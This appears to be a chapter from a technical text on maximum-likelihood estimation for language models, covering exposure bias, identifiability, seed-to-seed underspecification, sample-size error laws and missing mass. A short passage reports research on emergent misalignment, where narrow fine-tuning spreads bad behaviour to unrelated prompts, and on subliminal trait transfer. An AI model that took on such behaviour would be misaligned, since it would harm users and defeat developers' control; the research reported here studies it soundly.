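During training, a language model predicts each token from real text. When it generates, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, so one mistake can lead it into text unlike its training data, where further mistakes are more likely. This effect is called *exposure bias*. Suppose a model that imitates a driver has a 0.001 probability of making a mistake at each step. Over 100 steps, it averages 0.1 bad steps if it recovers immediately after each mistake, but about 4.9 if it never recovers after the first. For short runs without recovery, the average number of bad steps grows roughly with the square of the run's length.

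Rohatgi and colleagues use "error amplification" and "exposure bias" for the same phenomenon, but Jiang and colleagues separate them because error amplification can occur without exposure bias. In their example, token probabilities depend only on the context, not on earlier tokens, so mistakes in the model's output cannot cause later ones. The error still grows relative to the best achievable error because the log loss puts so much weight on the rare context.

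Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters in practice. *Scheduled sampling*, a remedy proposed in 2015, sometimes feeds the model its own tokens during training while still requiring it to predict the real next token. Ferenc Huszár objected the same year that this objective is improper, meaning that even the true distribution may not minimise it. The source that produces A or B and then repeats the letter illustrates his objection. Maximum likelihood would learn the repetition. But if training replaces the first letter with the model's own draw, that letter is independent of the real second letter, so the best prediction is A or B with equal probability.

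## What a perfect fit leaves undetermined

If a fitted model's KL divergence from the true distribution is exactly zero, the model gives every possible document its true probability. But someone who types a prompt depends on a *conditional* distribution, the probabilities of the possible continuations given that context. A researcher who looks inside the network hopes that its parameters, or the activations they produce, reflect the data and not an accident of training. A divergence of zero fixes the conditional distributions only for contexts that can occur under the true distribution, and in a neural network it does not fix the parameters.

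### Swapping two hidden units

Statisticians call a model class *identifiable* if different parameters always give different distributions. Wald's theorem requires this, and neural networks violate it. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units that gives a 1 the log-odds

$$f(x) = 2\tanh(x) - \tanh(3x),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. One unit has the parameters (2, 1) and the other has (−1, 3). If the units trade places, the list of parameters changes from (2, 1, −1, 3) to (−1, 3, 2, 1), but the sum is the same for every x. No amount of data can favour one list over the other. The average of the two lists is (0.5, 2, 0.5, 2), which gives a different function, tanh(2x). At x = 1 the original network gives a 1 a probability of 0.629, and the averaged one gives it 0.724.

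The units in a layer of 1,000 can be reordered, along with their weights, in about 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways without changing the network's function. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes another change that preserves the function in networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A unit's incoming weights can be multiplied by a positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by the same number. For some networks, these are the only changes that preserve the function. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) cites proofs that, under certain conditions, the function of a tanh network determines its parameters up to reordering and sign flips.

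When several parameter values give the true distribution, maximum likelihood can still be consistent in a weaker sense, where the estimate approaches the set of those values but may not converge to any one of them. Redner's *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions* (1981) extended Wald's result to mixtures in this weaker sense. For example, if a mixture of two coins puts no weight on one of them, that coin's bias can be anything without changing the distribution.

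### Nearly equal predictions from different internals

Reordered units are harmless if a researcher knows about them. The last step of a language model leaves a subtler freedom. The network turns the context x into a list of numbers f(x), its *embedding*. Each token y has a list g(y) of the same length, and its probability is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). Rotating or stretching all the embeddings leaves every probability unchanged if the token lists are adjusted to compensate. If two such models agree on every probability and their lists span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's embeddings into the other's.

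The same conclusion does not follow when two models only nearly agree. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the average KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while no linear map relates their embeddings. This is possible because large relative differences in the probabilities of unlikely labels can add very little to the divergence. Suppose two image classifiers both give "truck" a probability of 0.9999 for some photograph. One gives "ship" 0.00009 and "horse" 0.00001, and the other reverses these. Their divergence is only 0.0002 nats, but one network places the photograph near the ships and the other near the horses. In a simulation of the paper's construction, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats as the models grew more confident, but the correlation between the two sets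 of embeddings stayed around 0.001. A perfect linear relation would give a correlation of 1.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, showed a similar pattern. In one run, the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another, between the automobiles and the horses. The two networks had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but the divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, so their distributions were not close. The experiment is evidence that models with nearly equal losses can differ. The evidence for models whose divergence is near zero comes from the theorem and the simulation.

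A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), tested *distillation*, in which a student network learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. The networks were trained on images of birds, and a linear classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's embeddings. Students trained to minimise KL divergence named the birds about as accurately as the teacher, but the classifier recovered the attributes from their embeddings at barely above the chance rate of 1 in 33. Students trained to match the teacher's unnormalised log-probabilities kept much more of this structure. However, they also ended with a lower KL divergence than the students trained to minimise it, so their closer fit may explain part of the difference.

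The paper proves that a small KL divergence limits the squared distance between the two models' log-probabilities, but this limit includes a factor of 4(ln τ)²/τ, where τ is a lower bound on every probability that either model assigns. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million.

### Contexts that rarely or never occur

A perfect fit constrains a model's predictions even less in improbable contexts than for improbable labels. The conditional probability p(b | a) = p(a, b)/p(a) is 0/0, and therefore undefined, if the context a never occurs. For example, the source that writes A or B and then repeats the letter has no true distribution for the letter after a C. A network that fits this source perfectly still produces probabilities after a C, because the softmax turns any scores into probabilities.

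Such contexts arise for language models in practice. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately, on a smaller dataset, so some vocabulary entries appear rarely or never in the training text, as *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains. These entries, often called glitch tokens, can trigger unwanted outputs. *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024) compared Llama 2 models of different sizes, which share a tokenizer, and found only 1,070 glitch tokens common to them, an overlap of about a third.

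For contexts that do occur, the chain rule weights the error after each one by its probability. If a model is right everywhere except after contexts that make up a share ε of all token positions, and its average divergence there is D, its expected loss rises by εD per token. Take ε to be one in a billion and D to be 10 nats. The cost is

$$10^{-9}\times 10 = 0.00000001 \text{ nats per token.}$$

If the true next token in some context is always "yes", a model with an error of 10 nats there gives "yes" a probability of 0.000045. But if that context occurs only about once in a billion tokens, the error raises the average loss by about 0.00000001 nats per token, a million times less than the last digit of the losses that OpenAI published. A held-out set of ten million tokens has only about a 1% chance of containing the context at all. Two models can therefore have the same measured loss and answer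 an unusual prompt in opposite ways.

The training set can rule out errors that barely change the average loss. Suppose a model is wrong by 10 nats in contexts that make up one position in a billion. A corpus of ten trillion tokens would contain about 10,000 of these positions, and the errors would lower the total log-likelihood by 100,000 nats, so the exact maximiser over a rich enough model class would not make them. But nobody trains a large network to the exact maximum, and a model within 0.001 nats per token of the best possible loss can still be wrong by 10 nats at one position in 10,000. If the contexts make up only one position in 10¹⁵, the corpus probably contains none of them, which is a case of the missing mass problem.

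The excess loss from this error also depends on which prompts the model is given. If 1% of the positions in use follow contexts of this kind, the same error adds an average of 0.1 nats per token. In general, if no context is more than W times as common in use as in training, the excess loss in use is at most W times the excess loss in training. Here W is ten million, so the bound is useful only if the excess training loss is extremely small.

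### Models that differ only in their random seed

Retraining a model can reveal this kind of freedom, which an ordinary held-out test cannot. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, called a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with equally good held-out performance. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and then tested the copies on unusual inputs. If the copies learned a misleading pattern from the training data, they should all fail in the same way. If their results vary widely, the training data did not determine how the model behaves on those inputs.

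A year earlier, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did much the same in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, using 100 copies of the language model BERT fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. Their unusual test used sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

| Models | Ordinary test | Unusual test |
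|---|---|---|
| 100 copies of BERT (McCoy and colleagues) | 83.6% to 84.8% correct | 0.0% to 66.2% correct on swapped subjects and objects |
| 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 (D'Amour and colleagues) | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% correct on heavily pixelated photographs, standard deviation 2.4 points |

Accuracy on the ordinary test barely predicted the image classifiers' accuracy on the corrupted photographs. The spread in accuracy was not large on every unusual test. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, it was only about twice the spread on the ordinary test.

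In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled 50 language models trained from scratch, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but on two sets of science questions, models that differed only in seed agreed only moderately on individual answers, scoring about 0.5 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

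Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between copies from the same collection. Early in training, the copies moved apart for a while even as each one's loss kept falling. Copies of the larger models later drew closer together, but copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they began. On infrequent tokens, the copies ended further apart than before training, as the arithmetic for rare cases would suggest. That result comes from a test text of only 4,662 tokens.

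*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three seeds at three billion parameters. But the measured effect of the paper's training method on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed.

Some of this disagreement concerns common inputs, because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Two models that give a fair coin a heads probability of 0.45 and 0.55 both have an expected loss only 0.005 nats above the entropy, yet they favour opposite sides. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) found similar differences between networks that forecast how much share prices would move. They trained the networks from identical starting weights on identical batches and changed only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates.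 The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the size of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. In eleven of twelve comparisons, changing the optimiser changed the predictions more than rerunning with a new seed did. Share prices are very noisy, and simple linear models did as well as the networks, so the effect may be a different size for text. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should choose optimisers partly for the kind of solution they produce.

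The starting weights matter most visibly on contexts that no corpus contains. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained transformers. A model with 1.2 billion parameters predicted one particular token after 6% of the long sequences, and a copy with another seed predicted a different token after 10% of them. A uniform distribution over the vocabulary would give each token about 0.002%. After one training pass through a corpus of web text, a model's internal responses to random sequences still correlated more with those of its own starting weights than with those of another seed. The remaining correlation was small, and small networks of the Llama 2 design had a far weaker bias before training.

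### Shared parameters

A network does not store a separate answer for each context. It uses the same weights for common and rare prompts, so what it learns from common text also changes its behaviour on rare text. This is the main objection to the arithmetic above, which assumes that errors after rare contexts can take any value.

How much the sharing settles depends on how limited the model class is. Suppose a model gives a 1 the log-odds a + bx. The contexts x = 0 and x = 1 are common, and in both the true probability of a 1 is ½. The context x = 5 almost never occurs. Training on the common contexts forces a and b to zero, so the prediction at x = 5 is also ½, whether or not that is correct. Now add a parameter and let the log-odds be

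$$a + bx + c\,x(x-1).$$

The new term is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, so c has no effect on the loss there. At x = 5 the term is 20c, so the model's probability of a 1 is 0.993 if c = 0.25 and 0.007 if c = −0.25. Ordinary gradient descent on the common contexts never changes c, so the prediction at x = 5 depends on the starting value of c. Training that also shrinks unused parameters would bring that prediction back to ½.

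Large networks lie somewhere between these two cases, and experiments confirm that training on one context can change behaviour on distant ones. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that such training shifted the network's activations in moderately to highly similar directions on the training prompts and the unrelated ones. The cause is still in dispute, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). Because bad behaviour can spread this way, shared parameters do not by themselves make behaviour on rare prompts correct.

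The connection can also depend on details of training. In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait, such as an obsession with cats, from number sequences generated by another model with that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) studied fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that restricts the change in the weights to a few directions. The trait transferred most strongly at an intermediate number of directions and did not transfer when all the weights could change.

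The claim that larger networks resemble one another more has better support. In experiments on synthetic data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar embeddings, and Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger language models became similar faster. But similar models can share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that two models often chose the same wrong answer, especially when both were accurate overall. Either shared training data or shared architecture could produce this pattern.

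## How the error depends on the number of parameters and examples

For a finite sample, the error of maximum likelihood depends mainly on the number of examples per parameter. In a smooth, well-specified model with d parameters and n examples, the fitted model's expected KL divergence from the true distribution is close to d/(2n) once n is large enough.

### Estimating the mean of a normal distribution

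The formula is exact when each example x is a list of d numbers drawn independently from normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown means θ. A candidate with means m has the loss ½‖x − m‖² plus a constant, where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squares of a list v, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is the average of the examples, x̄.

The KL divergence between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their means. Each of the d entries of x̄ has variance 1/n around the true mean, so

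$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat q)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar x-\theta\|^2=\frac{d}{2n}.$$

On the training sample, the fitted model has a lower loss than the truth. Expanding the squares gives the difference:

$$\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-\theta\|^2-\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i-\bar x\|^2=\tfrac12\|\bar x-\theta\|^2 .$$

The right side is again the KL divergence. In every sample, the fitted model's loss is lower than the true distribution's on the training data by exactly as much as it is higher, on average, on new data. The expected gap between training and held-out loss is therefore d/n.

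With 100 means and 1,000 examples, the expected losses are as follows.

| | Expected loss per example, in nats |
|---|---|
| Fitted model on its training data | 141.844 |
| True distribution | 141.894 |
| Fitted model on new data | 141.944 |

The error of 0.05 nats varies little from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 0.007. Ten times as many examples would cut the error to 0.005 nats.

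### Why smooth models behave the same way

Take a model with one parameter whose true value is θ₀. The expected loss has its minimum at θ₀, and close to a smooth minimum any curve looks like a parabola, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,I\,(\theta-\theta_0)^2 .$$

The curvature I is the *Fisher information*. It also equals the variance of the slope of a single example's loss at θ₀. *Statistical estimation with model selection* (Birgé, 2006) derives the behaviour of the estimate from these two facts.

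1. The slope of the average training loss at θ₀ has mean zero and variance I/n.
2. By the law of large numbers, the curvature of the training loss is close to I. The minimum of the training loss therefore lies at a distance of about slope/I from θ₀, which has variance 1/(nI).
3. The expected divergence is then about ½ × I × 1/(nI) = 1/(2n).

For a smooth model with one parameter, the expected divergence depends only on the number of examples, because the Fisher information cancels. For a fair coin, the Fisher information is 4 and the estimate from 100 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the expected divergence is about ½ × 4 × 0.05² = 0.005, which is 1/(2 × 100). With d parameters and n examples, the same argument applies in d directions and gives d/(2n).

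Samuel Wilks described how this law applies to training loss in 1938. As n grows, the distribution of the total log-likelihood that the fitted model gains over the truth approaches that of half a *chi-square* variable with d degrees of freedom. A chi-square variable is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables, so the average gain approaches d/2. On average, each superfluous parameter lowers the total training loss by about half a nat, however large the sample, and raises the expected loss on new data by about 1/(2n) nats per example.

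Hirotugu Akaike turned this into a method for choosing between models in 1973. *Akaike's criterion* estimates each model's loss on new data by adding d/n to its average training loss, and selects the model with the lowest total. (The usual form, 2d minus twice the log-likelihood, gives the same ranking.) Suppose ten extra parameters lower the training loss by 0.006 nats per example on 1,000 examples. The total gain is 6 nats, which is less than the penalty of 10, so the criterion selects the model without them. Ten useless parameters would have gained 5 nats on average.

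If the model class doesn't contain the true distribution, the gap between training and test loss depends on the ratio of the two quantities in the sandwich formula instead of on the number of parameters. For the single bell curve fitted to two humps, the mean contributes 1 and the variance contributes 0.19, so the expected gap is 1.19/n, compared with 2/n from Akaike's parameter count.

A false model can also predict better than a true one. For linear regression with a known noise variance σ² and p variables, Birgé shows that the expected total squared error is exactly σ²p plus the squared distance from the truth to the model. Dropping a variable reduces the first term by σ². If the variable's true contribution, in total squares over the sample, is less than σ², the smaller model predicts better even though it is false.

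The d/(2n) law does not specify how large n must be for it to apply. In Birgé's example, an event has a probability of at most 0.002, so even after 1,000 trials the number of occurrences approximately follows a lopsided Poisson distribution rather than a bell curve. The same problem arises in estimating a table of category probabilities when some categories are rare.

If the likelihood is not a smooth function of the parameters, the error can shrink at a different rate. Suppose n numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is the largest observation, which is below θ by θ/(n + 1) on average. This error shrinks like 1/n, much faster than the usual 1/√n. But the fitted model gives zero density to everything between the largest observation and θ, so the KL divergence from the true distribution to the fitted model is infinite at every sample size.

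### A bound that needs no smoothness

Squared Hellinger distance stays finite in such cases, and it allows a guarantee for any finite class. Suppose the class has N candidates, one of which is the true distribution p. For every δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum-likelihood fit satisfies

$$h^2(p,\hat q)\;\le\;\frac{2\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The proof starts from a single wrong candidate q and asks how often it can match the truth on the sample.

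1. Under the true distribution, the ratio √(q(x)/p(x)) has the expected value Σ√(p(x)q(x)), which equals 1 − h²(p, q)/2.
2. For n independent examples, the expected product of these ratios is (1 − h²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nh²/2).
3. The candidate's likelihood reaches the truth's only if the product is at least 1. *Markov's inequality* states that a non-negative quantity with mean m is at least 1 with probability at most m. The chance is therefore at most e^(−nh²/2).
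4. If h² is larger than 2 ln(N/δ)/n, that chance is below δ/N. There are fewer than N such candidates, so the chance that any of them matches the truth is below δ. Otherwise, the maximiser is one of the remaining candidates.

Without the square root in step 1, the expected ratio would be 1 for every candidate that gives no probability to impossible outcomes, so Markov's inequality would exclude none of them. The square root also limits the effect of very large losses, which is why the natural result concerns Hellinger distance and not KL divergence, as Foster, Block and Misra explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). They credit the general theory to Sara van de Geer (2000) and Tong Zhang (2006).

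With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.020. With a million candidates it is only 0.034, because it depends on N only through its logarithm. For the striped densities stored in 32 bits, the logarithm of N is about 3 billion, and each density is at a squared Hellinger distance of 0.068 from the true distribution. The bound therefore guarantees recovery after about 87 billion examples, a little over twice the roughly 39 billion at which recovery actually begins.

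The bound based on the number of candidate distributions is far looser for smooth models. If a computer stores each of d parameters in 16 bits, there are at most 2^(16d) candidates, and the bound on the squared Hellinger error is about 22d/n, where n is the number of examples. In the example with 100 means, the bound at 100,000 examples is 0.022, while the actual error averages 0.00025.

The same steps work when training only approximately maximizes the likelihood. If the trained model's average loss on the sample is at most g above the true distribution's, they give a bound of 2 ln(N/δ)/n + g. *A Fast Convergence Theory for Offline Decision Making* (2024) proves a similar inequality that holds for all candidates at once.

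Bounding the error for an infinite class requires a finite set of representatives such that every candidate is close to one of them. *Polylogarithmic Sparsity of Randomly Reweighted NPMLEs for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) uses this approach for mixtures of any number of bell curves, and *The Statistical Geometry of Latent Recovery in Hidden Markov Models* (2026) uses it for sequences that depend on an unobserved state. The fitted model may have more states than the source, so that many parameter values give the true distribution. The bound still holds because it concerns distributions, not parameters. For models in which d parameters act linearly on the log-probabilities, Foster and colleagues obtain a bound of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

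The sample size n counts whole documents. Document length does not appear directly in the bound, but it can affect N. If every position in a document has its own set of predictors, ln N grows in proportion to the length, but it need not grow if all positions share parameters, as in a transformer. Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate a simulated walking robot and an Atari player, and the performance gap between the models and the experts they imitated did not increase with episode length. Their results for text generation were similar but less clear.

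The argument also holds when observations depend on one another. If we treat one long sequence as a single outcome, steps 1 and 3 limit how far the fitted distribution of the whole sequence can be from the true one. *A Short Information-Theoretic Analysis of Linear Auto-Regressive Learning* (2024) points out that this limit need not grow with the length of the sequence, even though a longer sequence contains more variables.

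No such bound holds for the KL divergence of the maximum-likelihood fit. If a rare event is missing from the sample, a candidate that gives it zero probability can have the highest likelihood, and its divergence is infinite. Averaging the candidates avoids this problem. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) proves that the expected divergence is at most ln(N + 1)/n for a method that may return a distribution outside the class.

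A classical method gives nearly the same figure. It starts with equal weights on the N candidates and, after each example, multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the example. The weighted mixture's total expected excess loss over n examples is at most ln N, because the true candidate starts with a weight of 1/N. Averaging the n successive mixtures gives a single distribution whose expected divergence from the true one is at most (ln N)/n.

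### Two measurements for each mean

The d/(2n) law assumes that d stays fixed while n grows. Neyman and Scott's 1948 problem violates this assumption. A laboratory measures each of n objects twice. Object t has its own true value μₜ, and every measurement has the same unknown error variance σ². The laboratory wants to estimate only σ².

The estimate of μₜ is the average of the two measurements of object t, so each measurement differs from it by half the difference between the two. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average of the squares of these half-differences. The difference between two measurements has variance 2σ², so a half-difference has variance σ²/2. The estimate therefore converges to half the true variance as the number of objects grows.

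The fitted model also predicts poorly. Its expected loss on a third measurement of the same object approaches 0.65 nats above the true distribution's. With m measurements per object, the variance estimate converges to (1 − 1/m)σ², so it is still 10% too low with ten measurements each.

Using only the differences solves the problem, because the unknown values cancel. Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model*, blames the model rather than maximum likelihood, which was not designed for models whose number of parameters grows with the data. Le Cam, who is more critical of maximum likelihood, observes that the number of parameters cannot be the whole explanation, since the empirical distribution estimates a completely unknown distribution well, even though that problem has far more parameters.

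I think both points are sound, though Spanos's in effect restates the premise that fails. The empirical distribution succeeds because every example helps estimate the probability of each event. In the Neyman–Scott problem, only two measurements help estimate each mean, and the errors in the means all push the variance estimate in the same direction. Differencing works because the means cancel, but there is no similar cancellation in most models with many parameters.

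### Logistic regression with many variables

Logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome by adding up p variables, each multiplied by a coefficient, and treating the sum as the log-odds of a yes. Textbooks often describe five or ten examples per variable as enough for the classical formulas. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, worked out what happens when p and the number of examples n grow in a fixed ratio, for independent, normally distributed variables. They set the variance of the true log-odds to 5, which puts about 95% of the true probabilities between 0.011 and 0.989.

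| | Classical theory | 10 examples per variable | 5 examples per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate divided by the true coefficient | 1 | 1.168 | 1.499 |
| Standard deviation of an estimate whose true value is 0 | 2.66 | 3.35 | 4.74 |

In simulations with 4,000 examples, the estimates matched these predictions closely. The classical test for whether a variable matters was also unreliable. With 800 variables, it gave an irrelevant variable a p-value below 0.01% in 0.136% of cases, about 14 times as often as it should.

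The values in the table's two rows also determine how well the fitted model predicts. With five examples per variable, a new case with true log-odds u has fitted log-odds with mean 1.499u and standard deviation 2.12. A case with a true probability of 0.88 therefore typically gets a predicted probability between 0.71 and 0.99. Averaging the log loss over all cases gives the following.

| | 10 examples per variable | 5 examples per variable |
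|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of the truth | 0.435 | 0.435 |
| Expected loss of the fitted model on new data | 0.507 | 0.679 |
| KL divergence from the truth | 0.072 | 0.245 |
| The d/(2n) law | 0.050 | 0.100 |

With five examples per variable, the model's predictions are barely better than giving every case even odds, which has a log loss of 0.693, even though the model is well-specified and training finds the exact maximum likelihood.

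With still fewer examples, the likelihood has no maximum. If some weighted sum of the variables is positive for every yes and negative for every no, scaling up its coefficients always increases the likelihood, so the training loss approaches zero as the coefficients go to infinity.

Thomas Cover calculated the probability that a linear model can perfectly separate the labels when they are fair coin tosses unrelated to the variables. For n points in general position and a model with p variables and no constant term, it equals the probability that n − 1 fair tosses give at most p − 1 heads. In large samples, this probability changes from near 0 to near 1 around two examples per variable. With 1,000 examples, it is about 0.0008 for 450 variables and 0.9992 for 550.

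Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, found the threshold in variables per example when the labels do depend on the variables. It falls towards zero as the dependence gets stronger, and it also falls when the labels are unbalanced. If 90% of the labels are the same and unrelated to the variables, the threshold is 0.255 instead of 0.5. In simulations with 4,000 examples, the maximum always existed below 0.24 and never above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the result to other yes-or-no models and to a wider family of distributions for the variables.

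Some of the error comes from the maximum-likelihood method rather than from the data. Let R be the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, which measures their overall size. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, give evidence that the maximum-likelihood fit overestimates R by an amount of order R²p/n, although a finite-sample proof is still missing. They construct a corrected estimator whose error in R does not grow with the number of variables.

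Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026) prove in *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* that, when the variables are normal and have no effect, the chi-square approximation in Wilks's law holds if d^(3/2)/n approaches zero and fails otherwise, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. Roughly, the likelihood-ratio statistic has a mean of about d, and the approximation is off by a fraction d/n of that, or d²/n in total. This error matters once it is comparable to the statistic's standard deviation, which is about √d, and that happens when n is about d^(3/2). With 10,000 parameters, d^(3/2) is one million, so even a million examples are not comfortably enough.

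Chardon and colleagues also bound the gain for the worst possible choice of variables. With three or more parameters, the likely gain over the truth can reach the order of d ln(en/d) instead of d. The extra factor, ln(en/d), is about 5.6 at 100 examples per parameter. It disappears when the variables are normally distributed, whatever the true coefficients are.

### When many parameters give the same distribution

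The parabola argument works only if there is a single best parameter value and the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. In a neural network the loss can be flat in some directions. Statisticians call such models *singular*. In Sumio Watanabe's theory of singular models, a number λ, the *learning coefficient*, replaces d/2.

The coefficient λ measures how quickly the set of parameters with KL divergence from the truth below ε shrinks as ε does. The set's share of parameter space is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. In a smooth model, the set is a small ball with a radius proportional to √ε, so λ = d/2.

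Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and predicts a normal variable with mean ab and variance 1. If the true mean is zero, the divergence is (ab)²/2, which is zero whenever either parameter is zero. About 5.6% of the square of possible parameter values has a divergence below 0.00005. If a and b were the means of two separate variables, the share would be 0.008%. The learning coefficient is ½ for the product model and 1 for the model with two separate means, although both have two parameters.

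*Bayesian prediction* averages the predictions of all candidates, weighting each by its prior probability times its likelihood. In Watanabe's theory, the expected KL divergence of this average from the truth is about λ/n for large n. The formula does not apply to maximum likelihood, which picks one candidate and can have a much larger error.

Suppose each example consists of 1,000 independent, normally distributed numbers with variance 1. The model allows one of them, at an unknown position j, to have a non-zero mean t. The true means are all zero. When t = 0, j has no effect on the distribution, just as the incoming weights of a hidden unit have no effect when its outgoing weight is zero.

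Maximum likelihood picks the position with the largest average in absolute size and sets t to that average. The largest square among 1,000 standard normal variables averages about 12, so the expected divergence is about 6/n. The learning coefficient is ½, so the Bayesian error is about 0.5/n. With a million positions, the maximum-likelihood error would be about 12.5/n, while the Bayesian error for large n would still be 0.5/n. The maximum-likelihood error grows with the number of positions because the method selects the largest average from the noise, and the parameter count does not reflect this increase.

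For mixtures with a zero-weight component, *Refined Convergence Rates for Maximum Likelihood Estimation under Finite Mixture Models* (2022) bounds the gain in log-likelihood over the true distribution by a multiple of ln n, where n is the number of examples. Wilks's law would give an average gain of d/2 for d parameters, regardless of n.

Researchers can't calculate λ by hand for a trained network, so they estimate it by sampling. They draw parameters near the trained ones, with probability proportional to exp(−(n/ln n) × training loss). The estimate is n/ln n times the difference between the average loss of the draws and the loss of the trained network. In a smooth model it equals d/2, and flat directions lower it. A low estimate is evidence that Bayesian averaging over nearby parameters would predict well, but it does not bound the error of the single network that training returned.

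## Outcomes the sample does not contain

The d/(2n) law applies when the sample has enough data to estimate every parameter well. When a model estimates a separate probability for each outcome, as in a table of word frequencies, many outcomes may be too rare to appear in the sample.

### A zero in the table

Suppose an event has probability 0.01 and we make 100 independent draws. Each draw misses the event with probability 0.99, so all 100 miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. In that case, the maximum-likelihood table gives the event zero probability, because it copies the observed frequencies. The table's total variation distance from the truth is only 0.01, but its KL divergence is infinite.

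More draws make such a zero less likely but never impossible. After 1,000 draws its probability is 0.00004. An average that includes an infinite value is infinite, however unlikely that value is, so the table's expected KL divergence is infinite at every sample size.

The d/(2n) law still holds, because it describes the typical error for a fixed true distribution as n grows. But *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) points out that for any given n, some true distribution has an event so rare that the sample will probably lack it. The paper also proves that if each of K outcomes has an expected count of at least 32 ln(K/δ), the table's KL divergence is at most a constant times (K + ln(1/δ))/n, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 50,000 outcomes and δ = 0.05, this condition requires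 even the rarest outcome to have an expected count of about 440. Nobody can confirm from the sample that the condition holds, because the true probabilities are unknown.

### Estimating the missing mass

The *missing mass* of a sample is the total true probability of the outcomes that did not appear in it, which is also the probability that the next draw will be something new. I. J. Good published a way to estimate it in 1953, after working on the problem with Alan Turing.

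Take a sample of n draws and set one of them aside. Its outcome is new compared with the other n − 1 draws only if it occurs exactly once in the whole sample. If we do this with each draw in turn, the share of draws that would have been new is N₁/n, where N₁ is the number of outcomes that occur exactly once. This is the *Good–Turing estimate* of the missing mass. An outcome of probability p(x) occurs exactly once with probability n p(x)(1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹, so

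$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_1}{n}\right]=\sum_x p(x)\,(1-p(x))^{n-1}.$$

The right side is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws, because an outcome x is absent from n − 1 draws with probability (1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹. One more draw lowers the expected missing mass by less than 1/n, so the estimate is almost unbiased. McAllester and Robert Schapire proved in 2000 that, for any distribution, the estimate's error is very likely to be at most of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

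Suppose a naturalist records 100 birds of ten species. Six species have counts of 40, 25, 15, 8, 6 and 2, and the other four have one bird each. The estimated probability that the next bird belongs to a new species is 4/100.

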